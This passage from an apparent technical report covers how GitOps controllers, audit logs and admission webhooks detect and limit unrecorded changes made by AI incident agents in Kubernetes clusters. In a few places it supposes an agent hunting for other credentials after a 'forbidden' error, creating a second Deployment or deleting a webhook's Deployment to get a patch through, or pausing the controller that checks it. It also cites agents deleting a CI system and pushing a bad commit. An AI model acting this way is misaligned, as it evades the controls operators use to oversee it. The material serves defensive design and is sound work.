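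### Activity that leaves no difference

Drift detection compares states, so it finds an action only if the action leaves a difference. It misses an agent reading a Secret, the Kubernetes object for passwords and keys, because reading changes nothing. That read may matter more to a security team than any change to a memory limit. Deleting one of the "api" Pods also leaves no drift, because Kubernetes replaces it with an identical one.

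Commands run inside containers are harder to detect. According to the earlier coverage table, none of the GitOps controllers it covers can detect them, and the audit log helps only partly. GoLinuxCloud's *Kubernetes Audit Logging with Policy Examples* explains that audit events describe API requests, not processes inside containers. The log can show that an agent opened a session in an "api" Pod, but not which file it edited there.

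ayedo's *Keeping an Eye on Secure Containers*, a repost from the Kubernetes blog, describes a tool that the storage company Box built to deal with unrecorded changes to running containers. Box's developers deploy through Git, but they could still use `kubectl exec` to alter running containers, which might go on serving customers for a long time. The tool uses admission control to detect every such session, shows the session on the Pod, and terminates containers that someone may have altered. It doesn't have to identify what changed, because a replacement container starts from the original image. The same approach should work for agents, since their sessions go through the same API.

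Cloud tools have coverage limits too. CloudFormation, AWS's own IaC tool, checks only the properties that a template explicitly sets, according to AWS's *StackResourceDrift*, and it can't check some types of resource at all. CloudFormation can also compare a new template with live resources before a deployment, but it compares passwords and other secrets with their previously deployed values, not the live ones. If an agent changed the database password directly during an incident, this comparison probably wouldn't show it.

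### Changes that end before the next check

A periodic check can also miss a change to a field it covers. For example, an agent might raise the memory limit from 512Mi to 2Gi, decide after two minutes that this hasn't helped, and change it back. A drift check would find the change only if it ran during those two minutes.

Let d be how long the change lasts and T the time between checks. As in the earlier calculation for Flux, assume that the change starts at a random moment in the cycle. The chance that the next check comes in time is then:

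P(check finds the change) = d / T, for d less than T

If d is T or longer, a check always finds it.

| Change lasts (d) | T = 10 minutes | T = 1 hour | T = 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 20% | 3.3% | 0.14% |
| 10 minutes | 100% | 17% | 0.7% |
| 1 hour | 100% | 100% | 4.2% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 100% | 25% |

The last column is a realistic one for teams that run `terraform plan` every night.

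A nightly drift report can miss most of the changes agents make if a controller is also reverting them. If Flux reconciles every ten minutes, an agent's patch lasts five minutes on average, and the nightly report has about a 1 in 288 chance of finding it. The report would usually be empty even if agents patched the cluster every day. Flux detects these patches when it reverts them, so the team should collect Flux's events instead.

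Repeated changes are easier to find if their timing is random. With a check every ten minutes, the chance of finding at least one of ten separate two-minute changes made at random times is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But the changes in a conflict between an agent and a controller aren't randomly timed. In the earlier Flux example, the limit eventually stays at 2Gi for the last four minutes of every ten-minute cycle. An hourly check always falls at the same point in that cycle, so it finds 2Gi every time or never. Adding a random delay to each check solves this.

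A program that watches objects continuously has no interval between checks. Rafay's *Drift Prevention vs Detection* argues that tools that poll leave drift in place until their next cycle, and recommends Rafay's own product, which blocks changes as they happen. The criticism is fair for Flux, which checks on a timer. Rafay directs it at Argo CD, where it is weaker because self-heal can respond to a live change within seconds.

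### How automatic reversal erases evidence

When Flux restores the 512Mi limit at 03:10, the `kubectl-patch` entry disappears from the ownership record. An engineer who looks at "api" at 09:00 finds a Deployment that matches Git and no sign of the agent.

The Pod template with the 2Gi limit remains in an old ReplicaSet, the object that manages the Pods of one version of a Deployment. Because ReplicaSets outlast their Pods, DevToCash uses the ReplicaSets' creation times as a record of rollouts, but these times don't show who made a change.

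A ConfigMap has no such history. If an agent edits one and the controller reverts the edit, the cluster itself may keep neither the edited value nor the manager's name.

The team therefore has to save the difference before the controller removes it. A script that reads the Deployment after an alert will usually run too late if self-heal responds within seconds. A program that watches managed objects and stores every version outside the cluster is more reliable.

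The audit log can do the same job. At the RequestResponse level, the entry for the patch contains the whole Deployment just after the change, including the ownership record unless the policy enables `omitManagedFields`. The log keeps this copy even if the controller acts immediately. Auditing uses extra memory in the API server, so it makes sense to log changes to Deployments and other managed objects at this level and most other requests at the Metadata level. Secrets should also stay at the Metadata level, or their contents will end up in the log.

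The team could also let the controller report drift without correcting it, as Flux's "warn" mode does for Helm releases, and then save the change before reverting it. But a bad change would stay live in the meantime, which may be acceptable for a memory limit but probably not for a firewall rule that opens the database to the internet.

### Most drift comes from ordinary programs

Autoscalers, certificate managers and other operators routinely change live objects. An agent's unrecorded changes are likely to be a small share of all differences, so alerting on every difference would produce mostly false alarms.

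Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector reports 1,000 differences a week. Autoscalers and operators cause 940 of them, people with approved incident tickets cause 40, and agents' unrecorded changes cause the other 20. The detector's precision, meaning the share of alerts caused by agents' unrecorded changes, is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. An engineer would have to open 50 alerts on average to find one such change.

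Now the team drops every difference written by a known field manager, such as `kube-controller-manager`, the Kubernetes program that contains the autoscaler. Suppose this removes 920 of the 940 routine alerts, but also 4 of the 20 real ones. The team then matches the remaining alerts against its incident tickets, which removes the alerts for 36 of the 40 approved changes.

| Invented example | Routine | Approved | Agents' unrecorded changes | Precision | Share of agents' changes found |
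|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 940 | 40 | 20 | 2% | 100% |
| After dropping known field managers | 20 | 40 | 16 | 21% | 80% |
| After also dropping approved changes | 20 | 4 | 16 | 40% | 80% |

The engineer now opens 40 alerts a week instead of 1,000, and two in five are real. That share depends heavily on how often agents make unrecorded changes. If they made only 2 a week, about 6% of the alerts that passed the same filters would be real.

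The 4 lost changes illustrate a weakness of this filter, which can hide an agent's change when a program on the list writes it to the cluster. For example, if an agent raises the autoscaler's minimum from three replicas to ten, the autoscaler writes the new replica count. If the team lists Helm because its deployment pipeline uses it, the filter also hides an agent's `helm upgrade`.

A narrower filter would lose fewer of these. The team can ignore the autoscaler only when it changes the replica count, and cert-manager only when it fills in `caBundle`. For a tool like Helm, which writes many fields, it is better to filter by the account in the audit log, which separates the pipeline from the agent, though this too requires the agent to have its own account. Clients can choose their manager names, so a filter on those names is useful for sorting alerts but isn't a security control.

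Filtering by writer can't remove some false alarms, because nobody made a change. AWS's *Preventing false drift detection results for resource types* describes cases where a cloud service returns a value in a different but equivalent form from the one in the template. CloudFormation would then report drift. The developer of the resource type can prevent this by adding a rule that converts the value before the comparison.

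### Language-model agents as drift detectors

A language-model agent could do some of this checking itself. RIVA, the pair of checking agents that Abuzakuk and colleagues published in March 2026, guards against tools that return wrong information without an error message. In one of their examples, a tool uses a stored list of addresses to test whether a machine is reachable. If someone has since reassigned the addresses, the tool contacts a different machine and reports that the intended one is healthy, so an agent that trusts the tool will miss the problem.

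RIVA's two agents share a history of tool calls. For each property in the specification, the history lists the commands run so far, their results and a short analysis of each. RIVA must use a configurable number of different tools, K, before it reaches a conclusion. K was 2 in the main tests.

Abuzakuk and colleagues tested RIVA on AIOpsLab with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, running each task five times. The baseline was a ReAct agent, a single agent that alternates between reasoning and calling tools. To simulate a faulty tool, they made either the log tool or the metrics tool return an empty result. The table shows average success rates.

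| System | All tools correct | Faulty log tool | Faulty metrics tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The headline comparison, 50% against 27.3%, averages the two columns with a faulty tool. The faulty tools barely hurt the baseline on average, and RIVA was also well ahead when every tool worked, so this comparison is weak evidence that RIVA is a remedy for bad tools. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of RIVA's lead with working tools to splitting the work between two agents. Their own results make this doubtful, because RIVA with K = 1 has the same two agents and does no better than ReAct. The improvement seems to come from requiring a second check.

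RIVA with K = 2 also scored higher with a faulty tool than without one, which suggests that differences of several points may be noise. On tasks that involve locating a fault, its success rate fell from 40% to 20% when a tool was faulty. With K = 3 it failed every task, because AIOpsLab doesn't offer three different ways to check the same thing, and the agents searched for a third until they ran out of steps. Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest letting the system continue with lower confidence in such cases.

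RIVA used less compute than ReAct, at least in these tests. When all tools worked correctly, RIVA never needed more than 17 steps, while a third of the ReAct runs reached the limit of 45. RIVA used at most 38,000 tokens, compared with 78,000 for ReAct.

The benchmark tasks were to detect, locate and explain faults in cloud applications, not to compare a live system with its files, so the results are only indirect evidence about drift detection. Even the best success rate is too low to rely on. For a declared field like the memory limit, a server-side dry run shows exactly whether the live value differs from the file, without a language model. An agent would be more useful after the drift is found, for example to search tickets and transcripts for an explanation of the 2Gi limit.

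Requiring such an agent to check with two different tools is still a good rule, provided the tools are independent. `kubectl get` and an MCP server's read tool both query the same API server, so agreement between them is weak evidence. Reading the limit from inside the container would be a better second check.

### Drift in the agent's own configuration

An agent's behaviour depends on settings that can drift too. Suppose the incident agent's instructions tell it to open a pull request instead of patching objects that a controller manages. Someone removes that instruction during an outage and forgets to restore it. The agent will then probably make more direct changes, and the cluster's repository will contain no record of the cause.

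*AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation*, part of AWS's Agentic AI Lens, a set of recommendations for teams that run agents, rates the risk of having no drift detection as high. It recommends that teams define the agent's infrastructure in CloudFormation or a related tool, use CloudFormation's drift detection to compare that definition with what is live, and use AWS Config to continuously monitor settings such as model parameters. CloudTrail then shows who made a change.

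Prompts, guardrail settings and tool permissions are often managed outside CloudFormation. AWS recommends keeping them in a versioned store with access controls and requiring approval for production changes. Prompt changes would then go through the same review as code changes, which seems right because deleting one sentence from a prompt can change what an agent does to a cluster.

AWS also recommends taking regular snapshots of the configuration in development, staging and production, and raising an alert for any difference that no approved change explains. This can reveal drift that builds up over months. It won't reveal an unapproved change that someone made in all three environments, so comparing the configuration with an approved version is still necessary. The guidance includes no data on how much any of these measures helps.

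### Searching from the audit log

A team can also search in the other direction, by listing every write that an agent's account made to an object under GitOps control and then looking for a commit with the same value. This finds changes no matter how long they lasted, including the 03:04 patch that Flux reverted six minutes later. NSync, a research system for updating IaC files after live changes, also works from records of API calls.

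For finding agents' changes in particular, the audit log is probably a better starting point than drift detection if the agents have their own accounts and the log includes request bodies. It also records reads and container sessions if the audit policy covers them. Drift detection can't replace the log because comparing states never identifies the account that made a change.

But the log doesn't show which changes are still in effect. After a night of conflict over "api", it might hold dozens of patches from the agent and the controller. An engineer would have to replay them to work out the current limit, which a drift check shows in one line.

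Drift detection also works when the audit log has no record of a change. Suppose a team discovers that a Deployment's memory limit has been 2Gi in production for three months, while Git has 512Mi. The log files from the time of the change may be gone, or the audit policy may never have covered Deployments. Comparing production with Git still shows the difference, although the team may be unable to tell which agent made the change.

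## Preventing the conflict: blocking changes, sharing fields and pausing reconciliation

Drift reports and audit logs show the agent's 2Gi limit only after the agent has set it. A team can prevent the conflict by rejecting the agent's write, configuring the controller to leave the field alone, or pausing the controller during the repair. Most documentation for these mechanisms covers people and ordinary controllers, so the effects on an agent described below are mostly inferences from how the mechanisms work.

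### Read-only access

The simplest way to block changes is to give the agent an account that can't write to the cluster. In a walkthrough from CNCF, a diagnostic agent runs under a service account whose role allows only `get` and `list` on Pods, logs, events, Deployments and a few other types. The agent uses Mistral 7B, a small model that will sometimes be wrong, but the API server checks every request against the role, so a wrong answer can't change the cluster. The walkthrough recommends starting every agent this way, then adding permissions one verb at a time and reviewing each addition.

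Kubernetes permissions cover verbs and object types, not individual fields. A team can let the agent delete Pods, which restarts them without causing drift, and still withhold `patch` on Deployments. But `kubectl rollout restart` edits the Pod template, which requires `patch`, so an agent that can restart "api" that way can also change its memory limit.

The restriction has to apply to the account, not just to a tool. According to Flux Operator's *Flux MCP Server*, the server uses the permissions in the user's kubeconfig, the file that holds cluster credentials, unless it is in read-only mode. An agent that also has a shell can use the same file to make the change with kubectl.

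An agent that tries the patch without permission gets a "forbidden" error that lists the account, the verb and the type of object. The error doesn't mention GitOps, so the agent might assume the account is misconfigured and look for other credentials. The agent's instructions should therefore explain that a controller manages these objects and that changes go through Git.

Blocking direct changes also prevents the agent from ending an outage alone, though it can still propose a fix. According to Helix's *AI agent deleted our CI system*, the company's agent can now read the repository, create a branch and open a pull request, but it can't push to the main branch or run commands on the cluster.

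### Rejecting only the writes that conflict

Config Sync's optional drift prevention feature blocks changes to what is declared in Git and allows other writes. It uses an admission webhook, a service that the API server calls before saving a change.

1. An operator sets `preventDrift` to true in Config Sync's configuration.
2. After the next commit, Config Sync adds the resources it manages to the webhook's configuration.
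3. The agent patches the memory limit of "api", and the API server sends the request to the webhook.
4. The webhook denies the request because Git declares that field.
5. kubectl prints an error ending "fields managed by Config Sync can not be modified".

In Google Cloud's example, a Deployment's file sets the label `environment:prod`. Changing the label to `environment:dev` is a conflict, but adding a new label, `tier:frontend`, isn't. The agent could therefore still add a memory request that was never declared in Git.

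#### Why a rejection tells the agent more

When an agent checks soon after its patch, Flux often won't have reverted it yet. A rejection from Config Sync arrives in the response to the patch, so the agent doesn't have to wait or check again. The error also identifies Config Sync, whereas after a silent reversal the agent would first have to work out that a controller was involved.

The limit never changes, so Kubernetes doesn't replace any Pods. The agent also can't blame a later out-of-memory kill on a 2Gi limit that was no longer in effect.

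But when the patch is rejected, no one learns whether 2Gi would have fixed the problem, and "api" keeps crashing until someone merges a commit. The error message also doesn't include the repository or file to edit. An agent that treats the error as an obstacle might create a second Deployment, which the webhook should allow because it isn't declared in Git. No published test appears to compare how agents respond to rejections with how they respond to reversals.

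#### Google's warning about memory

Google Cloud recommends Config Sync's ordinary self-healing rather than the webhook for most uses. For the webhook to validate requests, Config Sync must load the cluster's OpenAPI schema, which describes every type of object. In clusters with many custom types, this can use so much memory that Config Sync's own components are killed. Google doesn't specify how many custom types are too many.

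The webhook can also block legitimate changes. If it is unhealthy, or a firewall blocks its port, Config Sync can fail to apply configuration. The webhook can also leave a namespace stuck partway through deletion, because it lets only Config Sync delete managed objects and so blocks the Kubernetes program that normally clears the namespace. Google's workaround is to delete the webhook's Deployment, which Config Sync's operator then recreates. An agent with permission to delete the Deployment could send its patch before the webhook is running again, so the agent's role shouldn't allow changes to Config Sync's components.

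Config Sync can read from a root source, which covers the whole cluster, or from a source limited to one namespace. By default, the webhook doesn't fully protect objects from a namespace source, because the source needs extra permissions first. If "api" comes from a namespace source without those permissions, the agent's patch may succeed even with drift prevention on.

#### A block aimed at the agent's account

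Drift Sentinel is an admission controller that doesn't depend on Config Sync. It compares the old and new versions of an object and allows changes only to fields that a rule lists as mutable. A rule can name the accounts it applies to, so a team could restrict only the agent. A rule that names no accounts applies to everyone and would probably reject the GitOps controller's updates too.

A team can first run a rule in "warn" mode, which allows changes and logs violations, then switch to "enforce" after seeing what the rule would block. Drift Sentinel checks only updates, and its default installation covers only Deployments and a few similar types, so new objects and edits to ConfigMaps are not checked. An annotation can also exempt an object from the check, so a team should test whether the agent can add that annotation in the same patch as its change.

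### Ignore rules in Flux

Blocking doesn't suit a field that another program has to write, such as the replica count that an autoscaler sets. Flux's ignore rules, introduced in August 2026, let an operator exclude individual fields from drift correction. Before that, operators had to turn off correction for a whole Kustomization or exclude the whole object.

A rule for the memory limit of "api" would go in the Kustomization:

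```yaml
spec:
  ignore:
    - paths:
        - "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/resources/limits/memory"
      target:
        kind: Deployment
        name: api
```

The path identifies the container by its position in the list, counting from 0. If someone later adds a container above "api", the rule will cover the wrong one. Without `target`, the rule would apply to every object in the Kustomization.

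According to Flux, what happens next depends on who owns the field.

1. The agent patches the limit to 2Gi. At the next reconciliation, Flux leaves that path out of its comparison, finds no drift and applies nothing.
2. Later, a commit changes the log level of "api", so Flux has to apply the Deployment. Git still has 512Mi.
3. If another field manager owns the limit through server-side apply, Flux removes the limit from its request and gives up ownership. Flux calls this "strip".
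4. If no other manager owns it that way, Flux copies the live value, 2Gi, into its request and keeps ownership. This is "adopt".

`kubectl patch` doesn't use server-side apply, so Flux uses "adopt" for the agent's patch. If the agent had forced the change with `kubectl apply --server-side`, Flux would use "strip". The 2Gi limit survives in both cases, but after "strip" the agent's field manager is the limit's only owner. If the agent later applies a file without the limit, the API server could delete it from the live object.

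#### What the rule gives up

The rule ends the conflict by excluding the field from drift correction. Flux then leaves any live value in place, so if an engineer later mistypes a patch and sets the limit to 128Mi, Flux won't correct that either.

Git also loses control of the field. According to the Flux project, Flux won't apply a Git change to an ignored field while another controller owns that field. "Adopt" should have the same effect after a patch, since Flux sends the live value. If the team commits a limit of 3Gi, "api" will stay at 2Gi until someone removes the rule. The preview command, `flux diff kustomization`, also follows the ignore rules, so it won't show the mismatch.

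When Flux first creates an object in a new cluster, it uses the value in Git. Production could run at 2Gi and a replacement cluster at 512Mi, and Flux would report no drift in either.

These Flux rules are meant for controllers that legitimately manage a field. An agent that patches "api" once and ends its session doesn't manage the limit afterwards. If the limit needs regular adjustment, the exception better suits a vertical pod autoscaler, which adjusts containers' CPU and memory settings.

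### Ignored differences in Argo CD

Argo CD's equivalent setting is `ignoreDifferences`. According to its *Diffing Customization* documentation, an operator can select the fields to ignore by path, query or field manager, for one application or all of them. A query can find the container by name, which avoids the problem with positions in Flux.

By default, though, the setting affects only the comparison. When Argo CD syncs for another reason, it still applies Git's value, according to its *Sync Options* documentation. An operator has to add `RespectIgnoreDifferences=true` to make syncs leave the field unchanged too. The table shows the live limit after the agent sets it to 2Gi.

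| Event | Flux ignore rule | Argo CD, `ignoreDifferences` alone | Argo CD with `RespectIgnoreDifferences=true` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next check, with no new commit | 2Gi | 2Gi | 2Gi |
| Sync after an unrelated commit | 2Gi | 512Mi | 2Gi |
| Sync after Git's limit changes to 3Gi | 2Gi | 3Gi | 2Gi |
| First sync to a new cluster, with 512Mi in Git | 512Mi | 512Mi | 512Mi |

The middle column is the worst case for an agent's fix, because Argo CD doesn't count the changed limit as a difference and can show the application as Synced until a commit restores the limit to 512Mi.

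### Five options from the kube-green case

*The Argo CD Ownership Conflict* compares a wider set of options for kube-green, a program that shuts down workloads on a schedule. On the author's cluster, kube-green shut down a Deployment at 20:00 and Argo CD restored it about five seconds later, with neither program reporting an error. The last column of the table is an inference about how each option would apply to an incident agent.

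| Option | Main cost for kube-green | Use for an incident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off self-heal | Direct changes anywhere in the application can stay | Only as a short pause |
| Ignore the replica count | Argo CD stops managing that field | Poor, because the agent's next repair may involve another field |
| Ignore only fields that kube-green owns | kube-green must keep using server-side apply under a stable name | Risky, because the agent can write to many fields |
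| Block syncs while workloads are shut down | Unrelated syncs wait too | Useful as a pause that ends by itself |
| Have a plugin set the replicas in the desired state to zero at night | A fault in the plugin can affect every application that uses it | No schedule to follow, so commit the fix instead |

The case study recommends the third option for most people. It works because kube-green claims only the fields it changes and always uses the same field manager name. An agent could also use its own field manager name, but Argo CD would then ignore all the agent's changes to declared fields the rule covers, including bad ones.

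The case study's claim about the second option, that a sync won't apply a new replica count from Git, is true only when `RespectIgnoreDifferences=true` is set. Without that setting, a sync applies the new count, but a commit that changes only the count may not trigger an automated sync, because Argo CD still marks the application as Synced.

The fifth option removes the disagreement rather than hiding it, because the desired state itself becomes zero replicas at night. It takes the most work. Argo CD caches the generated configuration for each commit, for a day by default, so something has to force a refresh at the start and end of each night.

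### Pausing reconciliation for one application

Pausing reconciliation suits a repair that has to stay live while people prepare the commit. In Flux, `flux suspend kustomization <name>` stops both drift correction and the application of new commits for every object in the Kustomization. To pause only the "api" Deployment, an operator can annotate the live object with `kustomize.toolkit.fluxcd.io/reconcile: disabled`.

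Flux can undo a suspension without warning if the Kustomization's own file is in Git and contains `suspend: false`. It overwrites the live setting with the one in Git, and reconciliation resumes during the repair. Leaving the field out of the file avoids this.

Argo CD has an annotation that stops all processing of an application, but Argo CD's *Skip Application Reconcile* describes it as experimental and generally recommends against using it for disaster recovery. The annotation also freezes the application's status, so the dashboard could still show Synced and Healthy from before the incident. Turning off automated sync is safer because Argo CD still reports differences.

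Another option is a deny window, which blocks syncs for a set time. According to Argo CD's *Sync Windows*, each window has a start schedule in cron format and a duration. The window ends by itself, but cron schedules have no year, so a window for 5 October returns the following October unless someone deletes it. If a window names both an application and a namespace, by default it covers anything that matches either, which can block syncs for far more applications than intended.

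Config Sync's self-healing is always on, so the nearest equivalent there is an annotation that makes it ignore changes to a particular object.

#### What else goes uncorrected

Suppose the Kustomization for "api" also contains a login service and the cluster's network rules. An operator suspends it at 03:10. At 04:00 someone deletes a network rule by mistake, and at 05:00 a developer merges a security fix for the login service. Flux doesn't restore the rule or deploy the fix until reconciliation resumes. It then applies everything at once, so if something breaks, the cause is harder to find. If the operator had paused only the "api" Deployment, Flux would have restored the rule and deployed the fix as usual.

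#### How a pause should end

Flux's suspend setting and Argo CD's annotation are on-off settings that don't expire. If an agent turns one on and its session ends, people may forget to reverse it. Each pause therefore needs a named person responsible for it and an end time, both recorded in the incident ticket.

A program outside the agent's session should warn the owner shortly before the pause ends, then resume reconciliation. If nobody has committed the fix, this may restore the 512Mi setting and bring back the crashes. But the owner would know when to expect them, whereas a forgotten pause could block security fixes for months.

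Before that, the owner has to choose between committing 2Gi and letting the controller restore 512Mi. If the team keeps 2Gi, it should merge the change and check that the controller has fetched the commit before resuming. Otherwise the controller could apply the old limit first and restart the Pods twice.

#### Who should be able to pause

The agent doing the repair shouldn't be able to pause the controller on its own authority. The controller is a check on the agent's changes, and an agent that judges success by whether the symptom disappears has a reason to remove that check. A pause can also affect services unrelated to the agent's task.

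Existing tools don't enforce this separation. ControlPlane, the company that develops Flux Operator, documents tools on the Flux MCP server that let an AI assistant suspend and resume reconciliation. A team can withhold these tools by running the server in read-only mode and denying the agent's account write access to Kustomizations.

In Argo CD, deny windows are part of the AppProject object, and Cattage's *SyncWindow* says that permission to modify that object is essentially equivalent to administrator privileges. An agent shouldn't have that permission just to pause syncs.

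It is harder to keep an agent from using Flux's annotation for pausing reconciliation of a single object. The annotation is set on the Deployment itself, so any agent that can patch "api" can also add it. Kubernetes permissions can't allow other patches while blocking this one, but an admission rule can reject the annotation when it comes from the agent's account.

The agent could request a pause for the on-call engineer to approve. If nobody can respond quickly enough, a small program could grant the pause automatically while paging the engineer. It would grant only one pause per incident, covering one object for up to 30 minutes. These limits are based on judgement rather than testing.

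### The case for emergency access

Some failures don't leave time for review. GitLab's *component_saturation_slo_out_of_bounds:kube_persistent_volume_claim_disk_space*, a guide for engineers who receive a low-disk alert, warns that Pods using a full volume may go down. The remedy is to enlarge the volume or find and clean up what is filling it.

Suppose the volume behind a database has 10 GiB free and fills at 0.5 GiB a minute, so it will be full in 20 minutes. The agent takes 3 minutes to diagnose the problem and open a pull request, and a reviewer takes 15 minutes to wake up and approve it. If Flux checks the repository every five minutes, the change could take 23 minutes to arrive, which is too late. An agent with direct access could enlarge the volume in the fourth minute.

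Helix would still keep the agent off the cluster, and gives enlarging a volume as an example of a change that belongs in a pull request. It argues that a direct change leaves no commit or diff to revert when something goes wrong. That is a good reason to avoid direct changes in general, but a database that is nearly full may run out of space before the pull request is merged.

A better reply is that the Git route can often be faster. Checking the repository every minute would cut the total in the example to 19 minutes. An alert at 20 GiB free instead of 10 would give the team 40 minutes. In *How I took down prod*, blendedlabs describes recovering from an AI agent's bad commit by reverting it in Git, about 11 minutes after detecting the problem. This case makes the Git route look slightly faster than it usually is, because a revert restores a configuration the team already knows and needs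 less review than a new change. The incident also shows that Git doesn't stop a bad change by itself, since Flux applied the agent's commit before anyone could react.

Emergency changes can also go through a commit. GitLab's *Break-glass* describes a second way for engineers to change server configuration when the normal one is unavailable during a serious incident. They open a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) on a mirror of the repository, which the procedure forbids for routine changes.

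These replies make emergencies rarer but don't eliminate them. Direct access is justified when waiting would cause serious damage and the agent can make only a small, predefined change. For the database, a role could allow the agent to patch one named PersistentVolumeClaim, the object that requests the storage, and a quota could cap the size. The account should work only during an incident, and every use should page an engineer and open a pull request with the same change.

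The pull request is especially important here because Kubernetes lets a volume grow but not shrink. The controller can't undo the enlargement, so it may not need to be paused. But its attempts to restore the smaller size will probably fail until Git has the new size, and those failures could block other changes in the same application.

Changing the memory limit of "api" is a weaker case for direct access. The crashes disrupt the service but don't usually cause data loss, so paging an engineer to approve the commit is normally enough.

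### Matching the mechanism to the situation

| Situation | Mechanism | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only diagnoses faults | Read-only account | Check that it has no other credentials |
| The agent proposes fixes and people approve them | Read-only cluster access and permission to open pull requests | Don't let it push to the main branch |
| The agent needs some write access but must not change declared fields | Admission control | Test the webhook's memory use and what happens when it fails |
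| An autoscaler or certificate manager always writes the same field | Ignore rule for that field | In Argo CD, add `RespectIgnoreDifferences=true` |
| A tested fix must stay live while someone reviews the commit | Pause for one object | Set an owner and an end time, and commit the fix before resuming |
| Waiting for review would cause serious damage | Emergency account limited to one predefined change | Page an engineer and open a pull request at once |
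| The agent keeps patching a field that the controller reverts | Stop the agent and hand over to a person | Don't add an ignore rule just to end the fight |

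## Copying a live fix back into Git

A team that finds a 2Gi limit in the cluster and 512Mi in Git can either restore the limit in Git or change Git to match the cluster. HashiCorp's *Health* describes the same choice for Terraform users. They can apply the existing configuration, which overwrites the live change, or add the change to the configuration so that the next apply doesn't revert it.

The tool can undo a live change by itself, but copying one into Git requires someone who knows where the value belongs and whether it should last. GitLab's *Terraform Broken Main*, a guide for engineers whose daily Terraform check finds a difference, tells them to overwrite a change made outside Terraform if it is temporary and safe to lose. Otherwise, they should find whoever made it and get that person to add it to the Terraform files. Where possible, GitLab overwrites the live change first and reintroduces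 it through a merge request. For "api", overwriting first would bring back the out-of-memory kills, so the commit has to come first.

Changes made during a single incident can need different handling afterwards. *Event-Driven IaC Operations with Azure SRE Agent* (Suri, 2026), written for Microsoft, which sells the agent, describes a staged example. An engineer responds to a slow web application by adding some tags, lowering the minimum version of TLS (the encryption protocol for web traffic) from 1.2 to 1.0, and moving the application to a plan that costs about $73 a month instead of $13. The next morning, the agent recommends removing the tags at any time, restoring TLS 1.2 immediately, and keeping the larger plan until someone fixes the slow code. The advice is sensible, but the demonstration is weak evidence of the agent's judgement because its instructions already prohibited reverting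 a critical change that was mitigating an incident.

The agent also opened a pull request that edited the application's code and the agent's own instructions but not the Terraform files, so an ordinary `terraform apply` would have moved the application back to the smaller plan. Committing the larger plan to the Terraform files, with a note to revert the commit after the code fix, would have prevented this.

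### Finding where the value belongs

In the running example, the file for "api" contains the limit itself, so copying the fix into Git means editing one line. Many teams generate such files from templates, which makes the right edit harder to find.

Grant and Richardson (2025), in *GitOps without Variables*, describe the work for an application deployed with Helm. An engineer first has to find the chart and the files that supply its values. The `flux trace` command helps by following the labels on a live object back to its repository. The engineer then has to work out which value to change. Suppose a Helm version of "api" looked like this:

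```yaml
# templates/deployment.yaml, used by every environment
          limits:
            memory: {{ .Values.memoryLimit }}

# values.yaml, defaults for every environment
memoryLimit: 512Mi

# values-prod.yaml, overrides for production
replicas: 3
```

Three edits would give production a 2Gi limit. Adding `memoryLimit: 2Gi` to the production file affects only production. Changing the default also affects staging. Writing 2Gi into the template affects staging too, and the values files could then no longer set this limit. All three remove the drift in production, so a drift check there would pass even if the edit was the wrong one.

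Charts from outside the company can be much larger. Grant and Richardson use one for Traefik, a program that routes web traffic. It has about 2,000 lines of templates and another 3,000 lines of default values and rules for those values, but for their purposes it produces only 300 lines of Kubernetes configuration. Someone who starts from a live field has to trace it back through those templates, values and rules.

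They solve this by storing the finished configuration instead of templates. Their company's product, ConfigHub, keeps one copy for each live object in a database rather than in Git. Because each object has its own copy, ConfigHub can copy a live edit back without searching for the right template. In a demonstration, they double a Deployment's CPU and memory with kubectl and pull the change into ConfigHub, where they can keep it or restore the earlier version. However, a setting shared by ten environments now exists in ten copies, so the team depends on ConfigHub's bulk-editing tools.

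### Leaving out temporary values

An engineer can't just export the live Deployment to Git either, because the export would also include Kubernetes' own data and values set by other programs.

ConfigButler's *GitOps Reverser* (2026) describes a program that copies live Kubernetes changes into Git without using a language model. It removes status and other runtime data, then compares the rest with the files in Git. It also supports simple repositories built with Kustomize, a tool that makes variants of a shared base configuration. For these repositories, it builds the configuration before and after its edit and commits only if the intended change is the only difference.

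The program can't trace a change in a Helm application back to its values file. With Kustomize, it can't yet write a patch that changes a field, such as a memory limit, for one environment when the object belongs to a shared base. So it could commit the 2Gi limit to the plain file for "api" but not to the Helm version above. ConfigButler describes the software as early-stage.

It also warns against using the program where two writers constantly change the same resources. A self-healing controller could be one of those writers. If Flux restores 512Mi before fetching the commit with 2Gi, GitOps Reverser will probably treat 512Mi as the latest live value and commit it, undoing the fix in Git too.

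Removing runtime data doesn't show which remaining values are temporary. If the agent had also turned on debug logging during its investigation, that setting would look as permanent as the memory limit.

### How NSync turns API calls into a patch

*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) introduces NSync, a tool for copying live changes into Terraform files. Five of the seven authors work at AWS.

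One paper reports three common reasons why engineers bypass IaC, based on an unstated number of interviews with a major cloud provider. During incidents, engineers need a fix immediately. When they tune performance, they try many settings, and running a command is quicker than changing code each time. When they debug a live system, they turn on extra logging, tracing or dashboards. These changes probably need different treatment, since a team may want to keep an incident fix, only the last of many tuning changes, and none of the debugging tools.

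NSync works in five steps.

1. Collect. It reads the API calls that AWS's CloudTrail service has recorded. These include calls that created resources outside Terraform, which an ordinary Terraform plan would miss.
2. Filter. It drops calls that only read information, keeps just the final success when a program has retried a call, and removes details such as timestamps. In the largest test project, a trace averaged 3,736 calls, of which about eight changed anything.
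3. Label. A language model marks each remaining call as a create, delete, update, attach or detach, and adds the type and ID of the resource. The names of the calls can mislead. `CreateTags`, for instance, updates an existing resource.
4. Consolidate. Fixed rules reduce the calls to their lasting effect. If someone attached a disk to a server and later detached it, the two calls cancel out.
5. Patch. An agent edits the Terraform files to match.

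Yang and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 "intent identification", but these steps produce a list of lasting changes. If an agent had enlarged the database behind "api", the list would include the database update but not the reason for it.

#### Checking a patch without applying it

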